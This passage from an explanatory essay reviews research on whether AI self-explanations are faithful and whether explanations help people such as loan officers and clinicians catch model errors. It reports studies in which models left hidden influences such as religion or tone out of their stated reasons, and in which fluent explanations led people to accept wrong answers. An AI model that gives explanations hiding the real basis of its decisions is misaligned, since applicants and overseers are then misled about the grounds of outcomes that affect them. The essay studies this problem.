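The test is lenient in another respect, because Arcuschin and colleagues counted a statement that religion was "not a factor" as a mention, even if the decision did depend on it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, described demographic details in loan files as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Of the seven models tested, only Claude Sonnet 4 had a preference on religion that counted as hidden. The other six, including Grok, mentioned religion too often to qualify.

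The hidden influences also included details other than protected attributes. One was the tone of the application, which a language model had suggested varying. Gemma 3 27B approved formally written applications 4.4 points more often, usually without giving tone as a reason. A lender would need to know about that preference to decide whether to defend or reject it.

### Asking what would change the answer

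In another test, a researcher asks the model for a counterfactual explanation of its own answer. Suppose a model predicts that a patient with a blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease, and writes that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. The researcher then enters 110 in a new conversation, so that the model's earlier statements don't influence the result, and checks whether the prediction changes.

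Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tried this with seven models on simple predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. Without further instructions, the models usually proposed changes that would alter the prediction but were far larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest permitted area and the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors in 46% of cases. A rejected loan applicant given this kind of explanation would not learn how much more she needed to earn.

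When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually proposed one that was too small. In the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Unstable predictions don't seem to explain the failures. For one model, the researchers reworded the prediction task 50 times, and 91.4% of the failed changes still failed under every wording.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran the test on film reviews and pairs of sentences, using ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. The researchers also asked the model to name the key evidence before editing the text. The explanations then became more plausible, because the edits were smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked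 as important, but less faithful, because the edits changed the model's answer less often.

### Predicting the model's other answers

The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They object that hint tests work only when planted cues mislead a model, which happens less often as models improve. They also argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

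The observer in their experiments was another language model. It saw one patient's details and the first model's diagnosis, then predicted the diagnosis for a patient who differed in one or two features. It did this with and without the first model's explanation. If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the gain is

$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions about a model's behavior from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third, because it removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error. Measured this way, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped human readers make these predictions.

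But most of this gain remained when the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by less for the other families. About nine tenths of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another model could give from the case and the answer.

The rest may reflect some knowledge that a model has of itself, as Mayne and colleagues conclude. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of such knowledge in a different test. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. For each model's behaviour, the two models' predictions were equally good. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it remains unclear whether models have this kind of self-knowledge.

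An average gain is also weak evidence that any single explanation is reliable. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations in the 2026 study led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved.

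### Comparison with post hoc methods

Teofili and colleagues compared self-explanations with calculated ones. They tested three language models on ten datasets for entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as one customer who appears in two databases. To measure faithfulness, they used a deletion test, which tracks how well the model still matches records as the highest-scoring features are removed. A lower score means a more faithful explanation. They also checked how often a proposed change flipped the model's answer.

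| Measure | Self-explanations | Post hoc and hybrid explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, scoring whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, scoring single words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Proposed changes to fields that flip the answer | 63–81% | 82–100% |

Part of this advantage comes from how CERTA works. This post hoc method, which reached 100%, finds its counterfactuals by altering records until the model's answer flips, so the changes it proposes have already been tested. The self-explaining model proposed changes without testing them. This makes the comparison unfair as a test of skill, but it is also a good reason to prefer the calculated explanation.

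The self-explanations also depended on the prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1, the feature rankings from different prompts often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5. With two of the three prompts, Claude's explanations were much less faithful when its answer was wrong, which is when a reader most needs a good one. The post hoc methods were almost equally faithful for right and wrong answers.

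Post hoc methods are costly because each altered record requires another call to the language model. The hybrid method, ELLMER, asks the model for explanations in three ways, then uses a post hoc method to test only the features that appear most often in them. This gave almost the same quality as the full search and cut the cost by up to a factor of ten. Self-explanations may therefore be most useful for suggesting which features to test.

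In one such test by Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A complete investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, cost about one or two dollars. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped an observer predict the effect of such changes.

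### When a good argument is enough

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument for the reader to evaluate, not as a report of how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model generates the explanation that a patient is drowsy because two drugs are interacting. The doctor can check whether the patient takes both drugs, whether they are known to interact, and whether the timing fits. If so, she has a good reason to act, however the model produced the explanation. Similarly, a clerk can check an explanation that two invoices are duplicates because they share a number, a date and an amount by comparing the invoices.

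This works when the reader can check the stated facts and those facts are enough to justify the decision. The reader must also be able to notice what the argument leaves out, such as an abnormal blood test that points to another cause. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore propose that a medical model present evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. In experiments, fluent arguments have also persuaded readers to accept wrong answers.

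A loan decision is harder to treat this way. The officer can confirm that an applicant's debts take up 41% of her income, but that doesn't settle whether she will repay. If he refuses her because the model weighed that fact and recommended a refusal, he is relying on the model's judgment as well as its argument. He then needs evidence that the judgment is accurate, and he has reason to care what it is based on. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim is too strong for the drug interaction, where the doctor has independent evidence, but it holds for the loan.

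The actual grounds for a decision sometimes matter legally. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the wording and the purpose of the American rules on loan refusals require lenders to give reasons that reflect the real basis of the model's decision, rather than other reasons that could have justified the refusal.

Discrimination is the clearest case, because a refusal can be discriminatory even when every sentence in the explanation is true. In the pair of applications that differed only in religion, the rejected applicant could confirm that the model had her debt-to-income ratio right, but she could not learn from the explanation that it had accepted the same ratio from someone of another religion.

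## Whether explanations help people decide better

A loan officer can accept a wrong prediction even when its explanation is faithful to the model and based on sound data. Premise 5 is that the explanation helps a reader tell right predictions from wrong ones. Researchers can't establish this by studying the model alone, so they test it with experiments in which some people see only the model's predictions and others also see explanations.

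### Accuracy and error-catching

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting a right prediction. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of the model's wrong predictions that a person accepts.

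A person's overall accuracy combines the two kinds of case:

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,r$$

Here $p$ is the share of the model's predictions that are right, $a$ is the share of right predictions that the person follows, and $r$ is the share of wrong predictions that the person corrects. An explanation can raise $a$ and lower $r$ at the same time. The invented figures below are for a loan officer who decides 100 files with a model that gets 80 of them right.

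| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong predictions corrected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 78 |

The officer makes six more correct decisions with the explanation, but she misses 14 of the model's 20 errors instead of 8. She has only become more willing to agree, which helps because the model is usually right. If she had agreed every time, she would have made 80 correct decisions without reading anything. If the model were right about only 60 files, the same change in her behaviour would lower her accuracy from 69% to 66%.

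A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence for premise 5. A bank that keeps a human in the process to catch the model's errors needs to know $r$.

Many studies instead measure trust, which researchers can do with a questionnaire, but more trust is an improvement only if people trusted the model too little before. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies of clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and could either raise or lower it in two. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. In one, on chemotherapy prescriptions, clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

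### The average effect on accuracy

The largest summary of these experiments is a 2026 meta-analysis by Haag, which combines 33 studies from 27 articles. Its comparison of explained AI predictions with no support covers about 4,600 participants, and its comparison of explained with unexplained predictions covers about 7,700.

The experiments used tasks of very different difficulty, so Haag converted each result to a standardised difference:

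$$d=\frac{\text{average accuracy with explanations}-\text{average accuracy without}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy between people}}$$

The standard deviation measures how much people in the same group differ from one another. If it is 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.09 means explanations raise average accuracy by 0.9 points, for example from 70% to 70.9%. The last column of the table shows this conversion for each result.

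| Explained AI predictions compared with | Standardised difference | Gain if people's accuracy varies by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 5.2 points |
| AI predictions alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| AI predictions alone, low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.5 points |
| AI predictions alone, some concerns | 0.11 | 1.1 points |
| AI predictions alone, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 2.8 points |

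The first row mostly reflects the help people get from the predictions. The second row shows only what explanations add. Its effect of 0.09 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16, so the average benefit is probably real but very small. With an effect of 0.09, if accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 52.5% of the time.

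Even this estimate may be too high, because the weaker studies reported larger benefits. In the 17 studies at low risk of bias, the difference of 0.05 was not statistically significant. Leaving out only the four studies at high risk reduced the overall estimate to 0.07, which also fell just short of significance. These results make a large average effect unlikely, though they don't prove that explanations have no effect.

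One type of explanation could also work well even if the average across types doesn't show it. Haag found a difference of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these did not differ significantly from one another.

A recent review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), looks much more favourable. Of 34 studies that measured clinical decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and only four found no significant change in accuracy. But the review counts studies without weighting them by size, and many of the studies compared clinicians before and after they received AI help. In one example, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included heatmaps, but the AI's diagnoses alone might have produced that rise.

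Haag's meta-analysis has a more basic limit as evidence on premise 5, because it pools overall accuracy and does not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. An average gain of 0.09 could come from people catching more of the AI's errors or from people agreeing more often with models that are usually right.

### Heatmaps that revealed a biased model

In the most informative medical trial, published in the journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a model they had deliberately made bad. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

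Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI predictions, then six with them. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a model with a planted bias, such as giving a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps for the X-rays.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
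|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and this improvement could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible, but recovering all 11 points is very unlikely.

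This happened even though the heatmaps revealed the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour says there that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

A heatmap shows only where the relevant pixels are, so recognising a bias from it takes several steps. A doctor who sees colour over the bones has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that low density is a sign of old age, and that the model may therefore be predicting pneumonia from age. Someone who doesn't suspect a bias might think the heatmap is imprecise.

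A doctor who follows every step still has to make the diagnosis. Some patients over 80 do have pneumonia, so a prediction made for a bad reason can still be right. The bad reason is only grounds for ignoring the AI, which at best brings accuracy back to the 73% that clinicians achieved alone. Doctors may find it hard to ignore a diagnosis they have already seen.

In the experiments on gender bias, highlighting gendered words similarly led people to override the AI more often, but it did not make them better at choosing which recommendations to override.

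### Explanations in words

A written explanation might avoid the need to interpret a heatmap, since a language model can name the evidence in ordinary sentences. But people may find good writing convincing whether or not the answer is right.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three quarters also saw an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. No style of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy, but the explanations led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

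The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make decisions less accurate, but this did not happen. One reason may be that participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct. People outside an experiment rarely get such quick feedback. A lender, for example, may wait years to find out whether a loan was a mistake.

#### Arguments for an answer, and against it

Palod and colleagues chose questions whose answers their participants probably couldn't check. They recruited high-school graduates and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's highly competitive engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. The study had five groups of 25 people.

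| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Like the explanation in the loan officer's table, the one-sided argument led people to make more correct judgements overall but also to accept more of the wrong answers. Arguments on both sides did better, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone.

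Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and the model's reasoning increase false trust. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as those who saw no explanation, and those who saw the summary accepted them slightly less often. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and that share was highest, at 47.3%, in the group with no explanation.

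The differences could also be due to chance. Each percentage for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 14 percentage points. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is 7.3 points, about half that margin.

Participants were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it after the AI answered. When participants called the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements in those cases were correct.

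#### Puzzles and law-test questions

Written explanations did better in one of the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used visual puzzles, in which a person works out the missing shape in a grid, and logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They chose the problems so that the AI answered about 60% of them correctly.

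In a first experiment with 27 students, explanations of an AI's answers raised the students' confidence but not their accuracy. The students solved puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. With the explanation, their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

The two later experiments gave different groups of 20 students different kinds of help. "Probabilities" in the table means that students saw the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer. A wrong prediction counts as corrected only if the student chose the right answer, not another wrong one.

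| Task | Help in addition to the AI's answer | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law test | None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law test | Written explanation from the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law test | Written explanation from an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
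| Law test | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students given written explanations corrected fewer than half as many of the AI's errors as students given probabilities. However, the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and no kind of help significantly improved on the AI's answer alone.

On the law test, students who saw the AI's explanations clearly did best. They followed more of the AI's correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, as premise 5 requires. They were also the only group to score above 60%, which they would have got by always agreeing with the AI. The other three groups scored below that.

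This is one of the best results for explanations in any recent experiment, but the experiment needs to be repeated. The groups were small, and the researchers had not calculated beforehand how many students they needed. The paper also prints identical test statistics for accuracy and for error-catching on the law test. One of them is probably a copying mistake, so it is unclear how strong the evidence for better error-catching is. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

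#### Clinicians who read written explanations

Two experiments with clinicians also had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Those who saw step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation.

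Part of that 7.2-point advantage may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, and in 15 when it gave only the diagnosis. The step-by-step explanations still had an advantage in one analysis that adjusted for such differences. Another analysis, limited to cases where the versions of GPT-4's advice were all right or all wrong, found no significant benefit, but it included fewer cases.

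The step-by-step explanations also did not clearly help radiologists catch errors. When both the diagnosis and the reasons for it were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 30.6% with the brief version. A third group saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. They followed the first one 80% of the time when it and its justification were wrong. Offering alternatives is therefore not enough to make people critical. The arguments against the answer in Palod and colleagues' experiment may have worked better because they gave people a reason to doubt it.

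An earlier experiment suggests that written explanations are especially persuasive. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to assess chest X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. Overall, explanations made no significant difference. But when the advice was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both.

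The most harmful explanations contained mostly correct medical information but accompanied a wrong diagnosis. With written explanations of this kind, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. Text and heatmaps together did help when good explanations came with right diagnoses and poor ones with wrong diagnoses, but a hospital can't select those cases in advance without knowing which diagnoses are wrong. Participants nevertheless preferred written explanations, and guessed that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both were equally accurate.

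### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations help in some experiments and not in others because people weigh, often unconsciously, the effort of checking a prediction against the benefit of getting the answer right. If checking with the explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem alone, many people will accept the prediction unchecked. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier.

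A simple formula, which is not in their paper, makes the trade-off clearer. Checking is worthwhile if

$$(1-p)\,q\,L>c$$

where $1-p$ is the chance that the prediction is wrong, $q$ is the chance that checking reveals the error, $L$ is the loss the person avoids by catching it, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose that one prediction in ten is wrong and each error costs £1,000. If an explanation would let the reader catch half the errors, checking is worth £50 per case. If it would reveal only one error in twenty, checking is worth £5. An explanation can therefore fail because it takes too long to use or because it rarely reveals an error. More accurate models also give people less reason to check. If only one prediction in a hundred is wrong, even the better explanation is worth just £5 per case.

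#### Five experiments with mazes

The researchers tested their account with 731 people who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. It explained its suggestion by highlighting a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path always went through a wall.

In easy mazes, people accepted about as many wrong suggestions with the highlighted path as without it. In the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, the path reduced overreliance and increased accuracy. It saved people a long search because they only had to check whether it crossed a wall.

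The form of the explanation mattered too. In one condition, people had to trace the path from a list of directions such as "left, up, right". These written paths contained the same information as the highlighted ones but did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. In another condition, the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted any wrong suggestions. This group was very small, but the result suggests that people don't follow the AI when they can plainly see that it is wrong.

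People also followed the AI's mistakes less often in hard mazes when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

Contrary to one of the researchers' predictions, the highlighted path did not reduce overreliance in mazes of medium difficulty. They suggest that these mazes were still too easy for the saving in effort to matter. That is plausible, but their account doesn't specify in advance how difficult a task must be for the saving to matter.

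#### How well the account fits other results

The account fits the broad pattern fairly well. A law-test question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check each step of a written argument against the text. In the puzzles, the student has to translate sentences into shapes and positions, which resembles tracing a maze from a list of directions. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could not check, and one-sided arguments mainly increased agreement.

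The JAMA trial also fits, because its heatmaps revealed that the biased model was unreliable but did not make it much easier to find out whether a patient had pneumonia. SHAP scores for a loan have the same limitation, since confirming an applicant's income and debt doesn't settle whether she will repay. The tasks in Marusich and colleagues' experiment were difficult for the same reason, as a person's age and education don't settle what they earn.

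The results for the expert explanations on the law test are harder to account for. Both the experts and the AI wrote arguments about the same questions, but students corrected 36.2% of the AI's errors with the experts' explanations and 47.5% with the AI's own. Students did find the AI's explanations clearer, which would make them easier to check. But Cohen and colleagues did not measure the effort of checking, and different AI models answered the puzzles and the law questions. The effort of checking is therefore a reasonable interpretation of their results, but their experiments did not test it.

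The maze experiments were also unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. Real explanations often have no visible mistake even when the prediction is wrong. In tests at several hospitals, chest X-ray heatmaps looked equally sensible for correct and incorrect findings. Such a heatmap is quick to read but unlikely to reveal an error. Quick checking helps only if explanations of wrong predictions tend to look different from explanations of right ones.

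#### Whether people check at all

Many people barely look at explanations when the benefit of checking is unclear. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

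Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. The researchers admit that they hid it too well, and the AI had agreed with every participant's first choice in that case, so participants had little reason to read further. The participants were also taking the task seriously. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, and those who decided within two seconds did no worse than those who took longer.

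People in the experiment spent a little over half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, and they abandoned a choice that the AI had agreed with in only 0.68% of cases. Deciding faster saves time, but it leaves little protection against errors that the person and the AI share. If the officer and the model both wrongly favour a refusal, the explanation is the last thing that might change her mind, and she is unlikely to read it closely.

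An explanation can also discourage checking by making the AI seem competent. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), studied 200 people who classified prices with AI support. Other things being equal, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to give up a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. But they also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes went with accepting more wrong recommendations. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but not these attitudes, so the evidence that the attitudes caused the behaviour is weaker.

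### How far the experiments reach

Most participants in these studies were students or people who earned a few dollars on the recruitment website Prolific. They had no training in lending or medicine and no responsibility for the outcome. Experience can change the effect of an explanation. In one study that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, marks on X-rays improved the diagnoses of emergency and internal medicine doctors but had no significant effect for radiologists. Laypeople's results may therefore overstate or understate what a specialist would gain.

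The clinicians in the JAMA trial and the two experiments on medical text assessed written cases online. They could not examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. In a real hospital, these options might help them catch the AI's errors with or without an explanation, but they might also have less time to study an explanation.

The AI in these experiments also made far more errors than most useful models would. It was wrong in 20% of the mazes, 40% of Cohen and colleagues' later problems and half of Palod and colleagues' questions. Researchers need many errors to study how people respond to them, but someone who meets one error in fifty cases may behave differently. Such a person would probably check less, based on the formula for the value of checking.

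Small samples make it especially hard to measure how well people catch errors, because only decisions on wrong predictions count. Suppose an explanation raises the share of errors people catch from 30% to 40%, a valuable improvement. An experiment needs about 360 decisions on wrong predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if the same people make several of them. Cohen and colleagues had 80 per group and Palod and colleagues about 100. Experiments of that size could easily miss a useful effect, and the effects they do find will tend to look larger than they are.

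*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), a review of studies with clinicians, compared four commonly studied factors: the clinicians' prior attitude to AI, their expertise, whether the AI gave an explanation, and whether it was right. Prior attitude and the AI's correctness had more consistent effects than explanations or expertise. Clinicians who trusted AI tended to accept its recommendations, and their performance fell when those recommendations were wrong.

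Nearly all the experiments last less than an hour, so they provide little evidence about learning. A loan officer who uses the same model for a year might discover that its explanations look different when it is wrong. But the officer would need to find out which decisions had been wrong, which is rarely possible for refused loans. Haag excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so the meta-analysis doesn't cover learning from explanations shown afterwards.

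## Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

When a loan officer refuses a loan because of a wrong prediction, the applicant can appeal. The reviewer has the applicant's file, the model's prediction and often an explanation of it, and must decide whether the refusal should stand.

An appeal contests the refusal, whereas recourse accepts it and aims for a better result next time. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote point out that the two usually require different features. Recourse depends on features an applicant can change, such as her savings, while an appeal may depend on features she can't, such as her race or sex.

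### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the lender's own standards, so an applicant can win an appeal without persuading the lender to change its policy. Let $Y$ be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not, and let a decision of 1 mean approval. The decision that is right about the outcome is simply $d^*=Y$. Since the lender can't know $Y$ in advance, it sets a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.50. The decision that the applicant's features $x$ justify is then

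$$d(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(Y=1\mid X=x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A refusal is *normatively contestable* if it is wrong about the outcome, and *epistemically contestable* if it is wrong by this rule.

The lender's actual decision uses the model's estimate instead of the true probability, and the recorded features instead of the true ones. Either substitution can make the decision wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues also define two weaker kinds of error, which concern people similar to the applicant.

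| Error | Meaning | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The applicant would have repaid | Neglected facts come closest |
| Epistemic | Her true features justify approval | Wrong feature values; conflicting predictions |
| Wrong decision nearby | The model wrongly approves or refuses someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Wrong estimate nearby | The model's probability is wrong for someone similar | A LIME score that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

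### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Their argument against relying on explanations in an appeal has four steps.

1. A lender should reverse a refusal when the evidence shows that it was wrong by the lender's own standards.
2. Counterfactuals, LIME and anchors report how the model responds to changes in the input. To find a mistake in that response, a person has to compare it with a rule of thumb, such as that very similar applicants should get the same decision, or that a higher income should never count against anyone.
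3. Even if the rule of thumb is right, a conflict with it proves only that the model is wrong about someone similar to the applicant.
4. Most models are wrong about someone similar, so this is not a good enough reason to reverse the refusal.

A model trained on a German credit dataset refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get, so a reviewer would rightly suspect the model. It classified only 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%. But a bad model can still be right to refuse a particular applicant, and the strange result doesn't show whether this one would have repaid.

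An example adapted from the paper's proofs shows why the third step holds. Each applicant has a financial score that equals her true chance of repaying, and the lender's threshold is 0.50. The model wrongly doubles scores below 0.50. For higher scores, its estimate falls as the score rises.

| True chance | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Right by the lender's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.48 | Refuse | Yes |
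| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | No |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Yes |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Yes |
| 0.76 | 0.48 | Refuse | No |

The applicants at 0.24 and 0.26 are nearly identical and should get the same decision, but a counterfactual reveals that they don't. One of the two decisions must be wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. In this pair it is the approval, and in the pair at 0.74 and 0.76 it is the refusal. LIME does no better, because it gives the same downward slope for the applicant at 0.60, whom the model rightly approves, as for the one at 0.76, whom it wrongly refuses.

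The LIME result also requires LIME's formula to fit the model well. The formula's average squared error must be smaller than the variance of the suspicious feature's term in it. Otherwise the negative weight could come from LIME rather than the model.

Rules of thumb have exceptions too. A lender can treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only one of them is legally an adult, and a very high income may come from volatile self-employment. The rule about similar applicants can fail near any approval threshold, since even a perfect model with a threshold of 0.50 approves someone at 0.51 and refuses someone at 0.49. The proof assumes that the rule holds for the two people compared, which a reviewer can't take for granted in a close case.

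The argument shows that a strange explanation does not *prove* that a refusal was wrong. A refusal might still be more likely to be wrong when its explanation is strange, but experiments are needed to measure how much more likely. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such a conflict can be a starting point for an appeal, but consider it a very weak signal.

### Wrong and missing facts

The simplest ground for reversing a decision is a mistake in the applicant's record. Suppose a file lists debts of £12,000, including a £7,000 loan that the applicant has already paid off. The model predicts a 0.40 chance of repayment with the recorded debt and a 0.56 chance with the correct debt of £5,000. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the refusal is epistemically contestable if the model's decisions are otherwise right. This is a large assumption, but a lender can't reject it without doubting the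 model it uses for every other applicant.

Explanations are an unreliable way to find these mistakes. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its system has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual would alert her if it mentioned the ratio, which she can work out herself, but not if it mentioned her savings, and the software can't detect which entry is wrong. It is easier to show Aisha her record and ask whether it is correct.

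A file can also be accurate but leave out something important. An applicant's recorded income may be low because she has been on parental leave, and her file may not mention that she has signed a contract for a full-time job starting next month. Freiesleben and colleagues call such missing facts *overruling evidence* if all the facts together justify a different decision than the recorded features do.

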